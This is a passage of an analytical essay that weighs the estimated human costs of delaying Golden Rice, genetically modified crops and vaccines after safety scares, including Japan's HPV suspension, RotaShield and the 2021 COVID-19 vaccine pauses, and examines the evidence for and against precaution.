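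Health workers already give out vitamin A supplements, which reach about 75% of the targeted children worldwide and about 60% in India. Supporters of Golden Rice hope to reach the others through food their families already eat. Greenpeace, the environmental group that has led much of the opposition, argued in 2005 that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kilograms of the rice a day to get enough vitamin A. That figure assumes the child gets no vitamin A from anything else.

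Golden Rice passed food-safety reviews in Australia and New Zealand, Canada, the United States and the Philippines between 2017 and 2019. The two main estimates of the losses from its delay don't subtract any harm the delay might have prevented, which seems reasonable for this crop.

### Working backwards from a delay

Wesseler and Zilberman are agricultural economists. They asked how much harm the Indian government must have expected from Golden Rice for a ten-year delay to make sense. Nobody can observe that figure, which they call the "perceived cost", so they inferred it from the delay itself:

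1. They supposed that the rice was available in 2002 and that farmers would take it up along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off at a ceiling. They valued each year of healthy life saved at $500 and discounted future benefits at 3% a year. After about $20 million for publicity and breeding, the rice was worth $2.76 billion to India.
2. If the government approves the rice at once, it gets the $2.76 billion but also bears the perceived cost, which it cannot undo.
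3. If it waits, it eventually learns whether the cost is real. The economists assumed that this takes ten years on average and that the chance of a false alarm is 50%. If the cost is real, the government never approves the rice and gets nothing.
4. Waiting is therefore worth half of $2.76 billion, reduced again because the benefits come later. That comes to $1.07 billion.
5. A rational government waits only if approving at once is worth less than $1.07 billion. The perceived cost must then be at least

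2.76 − 1.07 ≈ $1.70 billion, or about $199 million a year over ten years.

This is the smallest cost that would make the delay rational given the paper's inputs, some of which are guesses. No data support the 50% chance of a false alarm. If the government put that chance at 90%, the same formula would give about $99 million a year, and at 10% it would give about $299 million. The health figures are cautious because they come from the pessimistic scenario of an earlier study of India. The optimistic scenario raises the result to $1,360 million a year.

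The formula also gives a dollar of feared cost more weight than a dollar of ordinary cost, because a feared cost is permanent and a delay is not. A feared dollar counts for $1.63 if the government expects an answer in ten years, and for about $1.89 if it expects one in two. Opponents therefore gain most by raising new doubts shortly before a decision, whether or not the doubts are sound.

The estimate of lives comes from a separate, simpler calculation. Introducing the rice in 2002 would have saved 5.57 million years of healthy life, discounted to 2002, and introducing it in 2012 would have saved 4.14 million. The difference is the 1.4 million "life years lost" that supporters of Golden Rice often quote. Without discounting, the difference is 2.0 million, which is ten years at the full rate of about 204,000 a year. These totals include years lived with blindness or illness as well as years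 lost to death. Some of the loss falls after 2012, because farmers who started late would still have been catching up.

At full uptake the rice would remove only about 9% of the harm that vitamin A deficiency does in India, so the estimate doesn't rely on an unusually effective crop. It does depend on the starting date. Wesseler and Zilberman treat the whole ten years as a decision by the government, and they define the lost benefits as "the economic power of the opposition". Their model has no term for the rice not being ready, so it counts any technical delay as government fear.

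There is evidence that opponents influenced Indian officials. A government working group recommended banning all genetically modified food crops, and campaigners linked Golden Rice to stories about farmers' suicides and dead sheep in areas growing modified cotton. This doesn't establish that Indian farmers would have had a usable Golden Rice to plant in 2002.

### A count of children

Abi Olvera's *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* (2026) covers eleven countries from 2006 to 2024 and estimates about 106,000 child deaths, with a range of 71,000 to 141,000. India accounts for 79,000 of them. Olvera publishes the full code, so anyone can change an assumption and see how the estimate changes.

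The calculation starts with the number of children who died before age five in each country and year. It takes the share of those deaths due to vitamin A deficiency, removes the children whom supplements already protect, and multiplies by the share of rice that would have been Golden Rice and by how effective the rice is.

The benefit of Golden Rice depends on how much beta-carotene is left when the rice is eaten. In the model, an Indian child eats about 119 grams of rice a day. That rice contains 750 micrograms of beta-carotene at 6.3 micrograms per gram, the midpoint of field measurements in the Philippines (3.6) and Bangladesh (about 9). Storage removes 35% of the beta-carotene, and cooking removes 40% of what is left. According to a study of healthy adults, the body needs 3.8 micrograms of beta-carotene to make one of vitamin A, so the child gets 77 micrograms of vitamin A, or 19% of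 the daily requirement.

Olvera then assumes that a small dose has a disproportionately large effect, so 19% of the requirement brings 37% of the full benefit. Uptake follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 70% of the rice that each country could realistically switch, and it reaches half of that ceiling after eight years.

The published range reflects only uncertainty about how much vitamin A reduces child deaths. Pooled trials give a reduction of 12% or 24%, depending on the statistical method, and Olvera uses the midpoint. The table shows the same formula's results when one other input changes at a time, except in the second row, which widens the uncertainty about mortality.

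| Assumption changed | Child deaths, 2006–2024 |
|---|---|
| None (Olvera's central estimate) | 106,000 |
| Vitamin A cuts child deaths by 4%, as in the largest single trial | 24,000 |
| Grain as rich in beta-carotene as the Bangladeshi lines | 131,000 |
| Only 13% of beta-carotene survives storage | 40,000 |
| The body converts beta-carotene at the standard rate for plants, 12 to 1 | 53,000 |
| Benefit strictly proportional to the dose | 54,000 |
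| Launch in India in 2014 instead of 2009 | 54,000 |
| Launch in India in 2019 instead of 2009 | 31,000 |

Olvera rejects the 4% figure because nobody should rely on a single trial, which is fair. The storage figure is more worrying. The model assumes that 65% of the beta-carotene survives three to six months, but one laboratory study found about 60% left after three weeks and 13% after ten. Poor families who store their own harvest would lose the most.

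The Indian data are another weak point. The model assumes that 57% of Indian children were deficient in 2000 and that the share fell slowly to about 40% in 2017. A national survey in 2016–18, using a newer method, found 17.5%. Using the survey figure would roughly halve the estimated Indian deaths in those years. Olvera's total of 7 to 12 million years of healthy life lost is even less reliable. Most of it comes from blindness, and the calculation assumes that each blinded child lives about 35 more years, although more than half of such children die within a year.

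The loss is still not trivial, since even the lowest figure in the table is 24,000 children, and several of the changes could partly cancel each other out. The launch date matters as much as any of the biological assumptions. Moving it ten years later in India alone removes 70% of the deaths before 2024, because the deficiency was declining and new seed takes years to spread. Olvera assumes that the current version of the rice was ready by 2005 and attributes the entire delay after that to a campaign led by Greenpeace.

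### Was the rice ready?

Glenn Stone, an anthropologist, and Dominic Glover, a rice researcher, think public opposition was not what kept Golden Rice out of farmers' fields. *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*, from Washington University in St. Louis, summarised their 2016 study of rice breeding in the Philippines, where the leading work was under way. Breeders there could not get Golden Rice to yield as much as the varieties farmers already grew, and nobody had asked the regulator to approve it. Activists destroyed a field trial in 2013, but it was one small plot among many trials in different places over many years.

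Stone does not routinely oppose modified crops. He had argued that Golden Rice deserved a chance, and he supported work on a modified cassava for African farmers. He and Glover also question the benefits of Golden Rice. In 2016 nobody knew whether badly undernourished children could convert its beta-carotene into vitamin A, and the Philippines had already reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means.

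Lower yield is a serious obstacle in itself, because poor farmers are unlikely to plant a lower-yielding rice for the sake of vitamins, and a government that approved it would gain little. If Stone and Glover are right, plant breeding problems caused most of the years of delay that Wesseler and Zilberman attribute to fear.

The main reply is that rules can slow the breeding itself. Wesseler and Zilberman call regulation the "major stumbling block" and give the example of antibiotic-resistance genes, which scientists use as markers to find the plants that have taken up new genes. Many studies have found these markers harmless, but regulators prefer developers to remove them, which takes substantial time and effort. The science writer Ed Regis, in his book *Golden Rice* (2019), took a middle position and blamed the regulation of modified crops more than the activists. As in the dispute over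 nuclear construction costs, a technical delay may itself be a result of public concern.

That reply is limited because rules can explain why breeders needed more time, but not how much more. Protest was also not the only reason for the rules, since a government would want to check any new way of altering a staple food.

The Philippine record allows a better estimate for the later years. The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), a government body, applied for field trials and for approval as food in February 2017. It received the field-trial permit in May 2019, almost 27 months later. During that time Greenpeace and a network of farmers and scientists called MASIPAG demanded hearings, and a government commission held two meetings with critics. Approval for food followed in December 2019 and for commercial planting in July 2021. By comparison, a Philippine biosafety official quoted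 in ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) put a standard evaluation under the current rules at 35 to 40 working days. (ISAAA is a non-profit organisation that promotes crop biotechnology.)

So opposition may explain a year or two, perhaps more, of the four and a half years between application and planting permit. It explains much less of the fifteen years before that. An earlier lawsuit against a modified eggplant halted all new applications for modified crops in December 2015, but new rules had replaced the old ones by the following July.

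Opponents also had one legitimate grievance. In 2012 researchers reported that Golden Rice supplied vitamin A to children as well as pure beta-carotene in oil did, a result that Wesseler and Zilberman cite. The journal retracted the study in 2015 because the researchers had not told participants that the rice was genetically modified. Nobody challenged the measurements, but withholding that information gave people a reason to distrust the researchers.

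### The Philippine courts

The Philippines was the first country to approve Golden Rice for planting. Farmers harvested almost 70 tonnes in 2022, but the programme stayed small. PhilRice allocated 120 kilograms of seed to six growers for 3 hectares in the province of Pangasinan, according to DA Ilocos, a regional office of the agriculture department. The government gave the rice to local authorities in areas with high rates of malnutrition and did not yet produce it for sale.

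In October 2022 MASIPAG, Greenpeace and other groups asked the Philippine Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan, a legal remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The court issued the writ in April 2023 and sent the case to the Court of Appeals to hear evidence. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the planting permit and ordered an end to commercial planting of both Golden Rice and the modified eggplant. One reason it gave was the lack of "full scientific certainty" about their effects, Bautista reported in *CA stops GMO production*.

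The phrase comes from the Rio Declaration, but the court turned it round and treated uncertainty as a reason to stop the crops.

The Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) also ruled on a narrower ground. The rules required a local biosafety committee that included a local elected official to assess each field trial. None of the five members who endorsed the 2017 application for the trial site in Isabela province signed as an elected official. One was an elected village councillor at the time, but she signed as president of a rural women's federation. PhilRice added an official in July 2019, two months after it received the permit. The judges held that "mere substantial compliance" was not enough, and that both the field-trial permit and the planting permit that depended on it were therefore invalid.

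A committee that included the right official might have reached the same conclusion about the rice. But the petitioners argued that the official's role was to give the community a voice, and the judges agreed. The developer could easily have avoided this part of the ruling by following its own country's rules, so the ban can't be blamed entirely on irrational fear.

The court modified its decision in August 2024 but kept the ban on the two crops. PhilRice then appealed to the Supreme Court. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), drawing on a US agriculture department report, reported that the appeal was still under review, the ban was in force and related government projects were halted. No Supreme Court ruling had been found by early December 2026.

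A July 2026 report of a successful Golden Rice harvest is not evidence that the crop yields well or that planting has resumed. ISAAA's *High-Zinc Rice Achieves High Yield in Ilocos Norte Pilot in the Philippines* (2026) announced a pilot harvest of Golden Rice, but the variety it named was Zinc Rice 2, a different rice. ISAAA based its report on PhilRice's *Healthier rice posts high yield in Ilocos Norte*, which describes a farmer who harvested 8.14 tonnes per hectare of this high-zinc variety and does not mention Golden Rice.

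Despite the ban, regulators approved another modified rice for commercial planting in April 2026. HIZ039, which PhilRice also helped to develop, is engineered to contain more iron and zinc. MASIPAG wants that approval suspended as well. In Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), the group argued that poverty and low wages cause poor nutrition and that the country should deal with those causes.

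Critics can most safely blame opponents for the delay caused by the ban, because opponents asked a court to stop the rice and won. But the ban accounts for a small part of the estimated loss. In Olvera's model, converting all Philippine rice fields would prevent about 130 child deaths a year. If the rice had launched in 2022 and spread along the model's uptake curve, it would have prevented fewer than 30 between 2024 and 2026. The ruling could do more damage elsewhere if it discourages other governments from approving the rice. Bangladesh, where full conversion would prevent about 270 child deaths a year by the model's estimate, has left an application undecided since 2017.

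Even without the ban, the model's 70% ceiling might be too high. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) describes a survey of 333 Filipino adults in which the strongest predictors of willingness to eat the rice were reliable information and confidence that shops would stock it. Years of litigation are unlikely to have improved either.

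### Other crops, and the harms they brought

Many opponents worry less about Golden Rice itself than about seed companies using it to win acceptance for modified crops that are more profitable and, in the opponents' view, more dangerous. Wesseler and Zilberman take this seriously as an economic argument. If regulators cannot cheaply tell good modified crops from bad ones, banning them all might be the cheapest protection. The ban then has to be judged on every crop it keeps out, including those with side effects.

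*Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Wesseler, Smart and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar model to three African cases. One is a cowpea that resists the pod borer, a caterpillar. Cowpeas are an important source of protein in West Africa. The paper estimates that each year of delay in Nigeria would cost $33 million to $46 million and lead to between 100 and 3,000 deaths. The estimate of deaths varies so widely because researchers know little about how many a larger harvest prevents. Nigeria approved the cowpea in 2019, so researchers can now check such forecasts against real harvests.

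Evidence from real harvests exists for maize, cotton and soybeans. In *National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, Hansen and Wingender (2023) compared yields before and after modified seeds arrived, between crops with and without a modified version, and between countries that allowed the seeds and countries that did not. This rules out many other explanations, such as good weather in one country, which should help all its crops. They found higher yields, especially in poor countries, and estimated that without modified crops the world would have needed 3.4% more cropland to produce its 2019 output. They concluded that national bans had limited the global gain to a third of its potential.

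That last figure is also simulated, on the assumption that countries with bans would have gained as much as similar countries without them. It is more reliable than the Golden Rice estimates because farmers elsewhere were already growing the crops, so the technology was clearly ready. But it measures the effect of bans, and not every ban is due to public concern. Some governments also wanted to protect their farmers or exports.

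The Philippines planted modified maize with little interruption, and the area grew from about 11,000 hectares to 741,000 in just over two decades. An economist at ISAAA's 2026 workshop for judges reported that maize engineered to kill insects raised productivity by an average of 30% in four provinces, although the seed cost about twice as much. ISAAA organised the workshop with an industry group, and farmers who choose expensive seed may already be better farmers, so the true effect could be smaller.

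These crops caused some of the problems that critics predicted, including insects evolving resistance to the toxins that the plants produce. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (Tabashnik, Fabrick and Carrière, 2023) covers 73 combinations of pest, toxin and country. Resistance strong enough to make the crop less effective in the field had appeared in 3 of them by 2005 and in 26 by 2020. In 30 others, the pests were as vulnerable as before.

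Weeds also adapted, because many modified crops tolerate a weedkiller such as glyphosate, which lets farmers spray whole fields, and the weeds that survive take over. Benbrook (2012), in *Impacts of genetically engineered crops on pesticide use in the U.S.*, estimated that herbicide-tolerant crops increased American herbicide use by 239 million kilograms between 1996 and 2011, while insect-killing crops cut insecticide use by 56 million. Weight is a poor measure of harm because some chemicals are far more toxic than others.

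When pests or weeds become resistant, farmers mostly lose the benefit of a modified crop and don't end up much worse off than if they had never planted it. The exceptions are farmers who never bought the seed but relied on the same toxin as a spray, or who now face resistant weeds from a neighbour's field. The simulated benefit should therefore shrink over time unless breeders keep replacing the seed, and a country that bans a crop for ten years may miss the decade when it would have been most productive.

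Golden Rice is not engineered to kill insects or tolerate weedkiller, so this evidence is not an argument against it. The evidence matters only if approving Golden Rice would have led to the other crops being introduced. Insect-resistant maize came to the Philippines in 2002, nearly two decades before Golden Rice had a permit.

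## Disease records after vaccine scares

Vaccine scares leave better records than closed reactors or unplanted crops. Health services count the people they vaccinate, doctors report many of the diseases that vaccines prevent, and regulators collect reports of side effects. Several countries have also reacted differently to similar scares, so researchers can compare them. Even so, the best-documented recent loss, from Japan's scare over the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine, is still partly a forecast, because the cancers that the vaccine helps prevent take decades to appear.

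### Japan stops recommending the HPV vaccine

HPV is a common sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Japan began paying for schoolgirls' vaccinations in 2010, and more than 70% of the girls took up the offer. In March 2013 the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* reported on a teenager who had difficulty walking and doing arithmetic after her injections. *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries* (Ellingson, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes what followed. Other newspapers turned against the vaccine, and parents, doctors, lawyers and politicians formed a victims' committee. Videos of girls with uncontrollable movements spread. In May the government's review panel examined the cases and found no safety signal, but the government still suspended its "proactive recommendation" of the vaccine in June.

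The HPV vaccine remained free in Japan, but local authorities stopped promoting it, and uptake fell below 1% within a year. *Human Papillomavirus Vaccination by Birth Fiscal Year in Japan* (Yagi, Ueda and colleagues, 2024) reports that 72% of girls born between 1994 and 1999 had at least one dose. Among those born between 2000 and 2003, 4.6% had at least one dose by March 2023.

The panel nearly restored the recommendation in December 2013, when it concluded that the girls had a functional somatic syndrome, meaning real physical symptoms without an identifiable disease. One headline read "Committee Says It's All in Their Head", and the panel backed down. According to Ellingson and her colleagues, this happened repeatedly until the ministry resumed the recommendation in April 2022.

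Other countries had HPV scares too. The table gives the share of eligible girls with at least one dose, from the same study.

| Country | Before the scare | Lowest point | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | about 95% | 47% (2016) | 89% |
| Ireland | above 85% | 55% (2016) | 73% |
| Colombia | above 90% | 6% (2016) | 60% |
| Japan | 70–80% | 0% (2015) | 39% |

Danish and Irish health authorities responded with national campaigns from 2017, built partly on the stories of women with cervical cancer, and uptake mostly recovered. In Colombia, uptake fell almost as far as in Japan after more than 500 girls in one small town became ill in what researchers call an episode of mass psychogenic illness. The Colombian case is a reason for caution about blaming Japan's government more than its newspapers.

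Better evidence comes from Japan. In fiscal 2020, while the suspension was in force, the ministry advised local governments to mail information about the vaccine to eligible families. That year 9% of tenth-grade girls had a first dose, up from about 1% the year before, and the next year 20% did. If letters alone raised uptake that much, official silence probably explains a good part of the fall. The suspension may also have done harm abroad. The European Society for Medical Oncology notes that it might have influenced opinion in Denmark, Ireland and Colombia, and one Irish parents' group exchanged speakers with similar groups in Japan and Denmark.

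### The predicted cancers

Kate Simms and colleagues published the main estimate of the harm in *The Lancet Public Health* in 2020. Their model simulates how HPV spreads, how infections turn into cancer, and how many cancers screening and treatment stop. They compared actual uptake from 2013 to 2019 with a scenario in which it had stayed at about 70%. According to ESMO's summary, women born between 1994 and 2007 will have 24,600 to 27,300 extra cases of cervical cancer over their lifetimes, and 5,000 to 5,700 extra deaths. Almost all of these deaths are still to come, since the oldest of the women were about 26 when the study appeared.

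Every further year without vaccination would add 700 to 800 deaths. About 525,000 girls are born in Japan in each of the relevant years. Under the model, vaccinating 70% of them, or about 370,000, would prevent about one death for every 500 girls vaccinated. The Danish figures are similar. Ellingson and her colleagues cite an estimate that over 26,000 Danish girls missed the vaccine because of the scare, which may lead to as many as 45 deaths, or about one for every 580 girls. *Potential for cervical cancer incidence and death resulting from Japan's current policy*, which uses a simpler model, gives slightly higher numbers for each birth year than Simms and her colleagues did.

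Screening records support the early steps of these models. *Dynamic changes in Japan's prevalence of abnormal findings in cervical cytology* reports that 3.96% of smear tests at age 20 were abnormal between 2010 and 2013, before any vaccinated women had reached that age. In 2014 and 2015, when the first vaccinated women turned 20, the rate was 3.01%. *Can Catch-Up Vaccinations Fill the Void Left by Suspension* reports that abnormal smears and infections with the two most dangerous types of HPV have since risen among women who came of age during the suspension. Nobody can yet check the later steps, from abnormal cells to deaths.

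Japan has recovered some of the loss. Simms and her colleagues estimated that 3,000 to 3,400 of the deaths could still be prevented if Japan restored uptake in 2020. That scenario required 70% uptake among 12-year-olds and 50% among girls aged 13 to 20, according to Hokkaido University's *HPV vaccine hesitancy in Japan could result in 5,000 additional death* (2020). Japan began its catch-up programme in 2022. Yagi told a health ministry panel in *HPVワクチンの2025年度末までの累積接種率* (2026) that 43% to 50% of women born between 2000 and 2003 had received at least one dose by March 2026.

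That is close to the share in the scenario, but it came years later. The largest group got their first dose in fiscal 2024, in their early twenties, and the vaccine does not clear existing infections. The eventual toll for women born between 1994 and 2007 is therefore probably between 2,000 and 5,000 deaths.

Yagi and colleagues projected in 2024 that uptake among younger girls would level off at 43%. Compared with 70% uptake, this would lead to roughly 300 more deaths for each birth year, long after the ministry reversed its position.

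All these forecasts depend on screening, the main substitute for the vaccine. Only 38% of Japanese women had cervical screening in 2011, against roughly 80% in Europe and North America. If Japan screened as many women as those countries do, fewer of the unvaccinated would die. (The losses may be larger in India, which suspended its introduction of the vaccine after a scare in 2010 and was still preparing to introduce it in 2025. Its death rate from cervical cancer is over four times Japan's. But India may have had other reasons to wait, such as cost, and nobody in this literature seems to have separated them.)

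### Did the vaccine cause the symptoms?

If the vaccine did cause the symptoms, the suspension prevented some harm. The best Japanese evidence is a postal survey that the city of Nagoya ran at the request of a victims' association, which also helped choose the 24 symptoms on the questionnaire. *No association between HPV vaccine and reported post-vaccination symptoms* (Suzuki and Hosono, 2018) analysed replies from 29,846 young women, about 42% of those contacted. After adjustment for age, none of the 24 symptoms was significantly more common among the vaccinated. Trouble walking normally, one of the most publicised symptoms, affected 0.3% of vaccinated women and 0.2% of the others, but the difference disappeared after the adjustment.

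Some results did suggest harm. Vaccinated women were more likely to have gone to hospital for heavy periods, irregular periods and severe headaches, and those who had one of the two brands also reported more involuntary movements. With so many comparisons, a few such results will appear by chance. But vaccinated women were also less likely to have many of the symptoms, including difficulty falling asleep. A vaccine against a sexually transmitted virus wouldn't help people fall asleep, so the two groups probably differed in other ways, and that difference could hide a small real harm.

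Suzumura (2025), in *A Reassessment of Serious Adverse Events After Human Papillomavirus Vaccination*, used the same survey to argue that the vaccine may be harmful. He looked only at vaccinated women and compared how many cases of each symptom began before and after vaccination. For 22 of the 24 symptoms, significantly more cases began afterwards. All 25 women who had trouble walking and gave usable dates said it began after a dose.

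This method assumes that if the vaccine had no effect, symptoms would be equally likely to begin before and after it. That is doubtful for teenagers, who develop more headaches, fatigue and pain as they get older. The two periods were also unequal, because Suzumura counted back 24 months from the first dose but forward 24 months from the most recent one, which adds the months between doses to the "after" period. Most women with symptoms gave no exact date, and after two years of news coverage, those who blamed the vaccine were presumably more likely to remember the date. Suzumura says the approach may not be conclusive.

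Campaigners in Japan had claimed that nobody had the symptoms reported after HPV vaccination before the vaccine existed. Fukushima, Hara and colleagues (2022), in *A Nationwide Epidemiological Survey of Adolescent Patients With Diverse Symptoms*, tested this by asking hospital departments across the country about patients aged 12 to 18 whose pain, movement problems or similar symptoms had lasted at least three months and interfered with school or work. They estimated that 20.2 in every 100,000 unvaccinated girls had visited hospital with such symptoms in six months, as had 19.8 in every 100,000 boys, whom the national programme did not vaccinate. Among vaccinated girls, the rate for symptoms that began after vaccination was 27.8. They warn against comparing the rates for girls, because the hospitals did not know whether 604 of an estimated 1,590 girls with symptoms had been vaccinated.

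The evidence doesn't rule out a rare injury. Describing a 2025 study of unvaccinated adolescents, Nagasaki University said that Japan still needed large comparisons based on objective records. By November 2014 the ministry had received 2,584 reports of side effects among 3.38 million vaccinated girls, and 186 of those girls had not recovered. At one death prevented for every 500 girls, vaccinating 3.38 million would prevent nearly 7,000 deaths, or somewhat fewer because many were already 15 or 16. Even if the vaccine had caused all 186 lasting illnesses, and doctors had reported only one in ten, the deaths prevented would still outnumber the lasting illnesses.

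### Whooping cough in the 1970s

The harm from whooping cough scares appeared much sooner, because an unvaccinated baby can catch the disease within months. In 1974 a British medical report linked the vaccine to neurological complications in 36 children. *Public Perception of SARS-CoV-2 Vaccinations on Social Media*, which reviews earlier scares, reports that British uptake fell from 78.5% in 1971 to 37% in 1974.

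*Impact of anti-vaccine movements on pertussis control* (Gangarosa et al., 1998) compared countries that kept vaccination rates high, including Hungary, Poland and the United States, with countries where opposition disrupted vaccination, including Britain, Sweden and Japan. Whooping cough was 10 to 100 times less common in the countries with high vaccination rates. Countries count whooping cough differently, which may explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

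The change within Japan is easier to interpret because it compares recorded cases and deaths, without relying on a model. Japan recorded 393 cases of whooping cough and no deaths in 1974. Uptake of the vaccine collapsed after two infants died soon after vaccination, and in 1979 an epidemic caused more than 13,000 cases and 41 deaths. Japan switched to a new vaccine in 1981 and cases fell again. Nobody showed that the vaccine killed the two infants, but even if it did, the 1979 epidemic killed about twenty times as many people.

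The new acellular vaccine contained a few purified parts of the bacterium instead of whole killed cells. Partly because of the scares, many countries later switched to acellular vaccines, which more parents accepted. But *Evaluation of Whole-Cell and Acellular Pertussis Vaccines* reports that their protection fades faster than that of whole-cell vaccines, which may partly explain why whooping cough has been rising again in several countries. In 2015 the World Health Organization advised countries to switch only if they could guarantee booster doses.

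### RotaShield

The alarm over RotaShield was justified. RotaShield was the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. US regulators approved the vaccine in August 1998. By July 1999 doctors had reported 15 cases of intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides into the next part and blocks it. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October, and the number of confirmed cases rose to 101, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*. The risk was about one in 10,000 vaccinated children.

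That risk must be weighed against the number of children who would otherwise die of rotavirus. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, a paper on rotavirus vaccines in poorer countries, puts American rotavirus deaths at 20 to 60 a year. Worldwide, the disease killed between 352,000 and 592,000 children a year, mostly in poor countries. The table converts these figures into rough results per million vaccinated babies, assuming 4 million births a year in the United States and 130 million in the world.

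| Per million vaccinated babies | United States | World average |
|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths without a vaccine | 5–15 | 2,700–4,600 |
| Deaths the vaccine prevents | 4–12 | 1,100–1,800 |
| Bowel obstructions the vaccine causes | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths from those obstructions | about 1 | up to 25 |

RotaShield prevented about 80% of severe illness. The table assumes that average protection worldwide would be half that, because oral rotavirus vaccines work less well in poor countries. It also assumes that American hospitals would save 99 in every 100 babies with an obstruction. The figure of 25 deaths comes from *Acute intestinal intussusception among children under five years of age*, a study from Burkina Faso that gives a death rate of up to 25% in developing countries.

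For a country with the average death rate, the vaccine saves over 40 children for each one it kills. In the United States it injures a hundred healthy babies to prevent about ten deaths, and *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* calls the withdrawal there prudent. If only deaths count, the American figures still slightly favour the vaccine. The case for withdrawal depends on treating an injury caused by a doctor as worse than one caused by a virus, and on the chance that a discredited vaccine would put parents off others. American parents could also get a dehydrated child to hospital while companies developed a safer vaccine.

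Poor countries had much less reason to give up the vaccine, but they lost it too. *A benefit–risk analysis of rotavirus vaccination, France, 2015* says that the American decision led to RotaShield's withdrawal worldwide. Health ministers elsewhere would presumably have struggled to defend giving children a vaccine that Americans had rejected.

*Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* says that the failure to test and use RotaShield in developing countries may have led to millions of deaths over a decade. That estimate looks too high. At the rates above, rotavirus killed 3.5 to 5.9 million children in ten years, and a vaccine with 40% protection would have saved 1.4 to 2.4 million of them only if every baby in the world had received it from the first year. New vaccines spread more slowly than that, so several hundred thousand deaths is more plausible. That is still a very large loss, although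 the decision was defensible in the country that made it.

Later rotavirus vaccines also caused intussusception, but at a lower rate of about 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 infants in richer countries, and regulators kept them. *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination* modelled their use in 135 low- and middle-income countries and estimated that they would prevent 74,000 rotavirus deaths and cause 201 deaths.

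### The COVID-19 vaccine pauses of 2021

In March 2021 some people who had received the AstraZeneca vaccine developed blood clots. According to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, 17 European Union countries had suspended the vaccine by 16 March. Two days later the European Medicines Agency said that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. The US health agencies paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on 13 April over a similar kind of clot, mainly in women under 50, and lifted the pause ten days later.

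These alarms were also sound, since the clots were real and sometimes fatal, though rare. Whether a pause made sense depended on age, much as the case for using RotaShield depended on the country. Many governments later limited the AstraZeneca vaccine to older people, who were at greater risk from COVID-19.

There are few estimates of the lives lost to the pauses. In *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19 disease* (2021), Faranda and colleagues simulated interruptions in France and Italy. They found that the interruptions would cause many more deaths than the clots, even under pessimistic assumptions about the vaccine, but described their calculations as rough estimates.

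*Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* reports that COVID-19 hospitalized 20.6 in every 100,000 US adults between 1 March and 17 April 2021, or about 43 per million over ten days. By the end of the pause, officials had confirmed 15 clotting cases among about 8 million doses, or about two per million. So for every million people whose protection the pause delayed by ten days, it led to up to 43 hospital admissions and prevented about two clots.

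The actual loss was smaller because Americans could usually get the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine instead. The calculation also leaves out a benefit of the pause. Officials used the time to warn doctors that heparin, a standard treatment for clots, could make this kind of clot worse.

### Does a visible pause protect trust?

Defenders of the 2021 pauses argued that if officials stop a vaccine at the first sign of trouble, people are more likely to believe them when they later say it is safe. Critics replied that people would remember the pause but not the assurance that followed.

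In *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, Jain and Lorgelly (2022) compared changes in uptake over 15 weeks between European countries that paused the vaccine and those that did not. They found no statistically significant effect on overall uptake. This is some evidence against critics of the pauses, but it is weaker than it looks. People in countries that carried on also saw their neighbours stop, so the pauses could have lowered confidence everywhere without showing up in the comparison. Vaccines were also scarce in Europe that spring, so doses refused by people who lost confidence could have gone to others who were waiting, with no fall in the number vaccinated.

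Confidence in the AstraZeneca vaccine itself fell. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* cites a study by Deiana and colleagues, who found that Italians shifted towards the Pfizer vaccine after the suspension, especially in regions where people searched online for side effects. Because people who avoid one vaccine can still take another, a pause may do little damage to a vaccination programme that has an alternative ready, and much more to one that doesn't. In Japan, the scare affected every available HPV vaccine, so girls had no alternative.

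A pause can reassure people only if they know why it happened and what the review found, and officials also struggled to explain the Johnson & Johnson pause. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, surveyed Americans during the pause and found gaps in their understanding of the official messages.

Japan's suspension is the strongest evidence against open-ended pauses. The ministry called it temporary, but it lasted almost nine years. Yagi and colleagues cite research by Larson and others that found public concern grew the longer the suspension went on. By contrast, the AstraZeneca review took about a week and the Johnson & Johnson review ten days, and each ended with a clear decision. Some of the causation may run the other way, since the Japanese ministry kept its suspension in place partly because the public was already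 worried. But its own panel had explained the symptoms within six months, and each year the ministry stayed silent after that gave parents more reason to think something was wrong.

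## Reviews of how often past warnings proved right

Critics of backlash usually cite closed reactors, unplanted crops and vaccine scares. Defenders of precaution cite cases in which governments ignored sound warnings for decades while people died. They argue that missed warnings have been far more common than false alarms and have done more harm, so officials who mainly fear overreacting are guarding against the wrong mistake.

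The best-known collection of such cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). Its 14 case studies include X-rays, benzene, asbestos, overfishing and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. The editors asked a specialist on each hazard to say when the first warnings came, what governments and firms did about them, and what the costs and benefits were. They also had to judge past decisions by the "spirit of the times" and not by hindsight, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

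The agency's director wrote in the preface that the costs of preventing a hazard are usually tangible, come soon and fall on particular people, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer and come later. Critics of backlash say much the same about the costs of stopping a technology.

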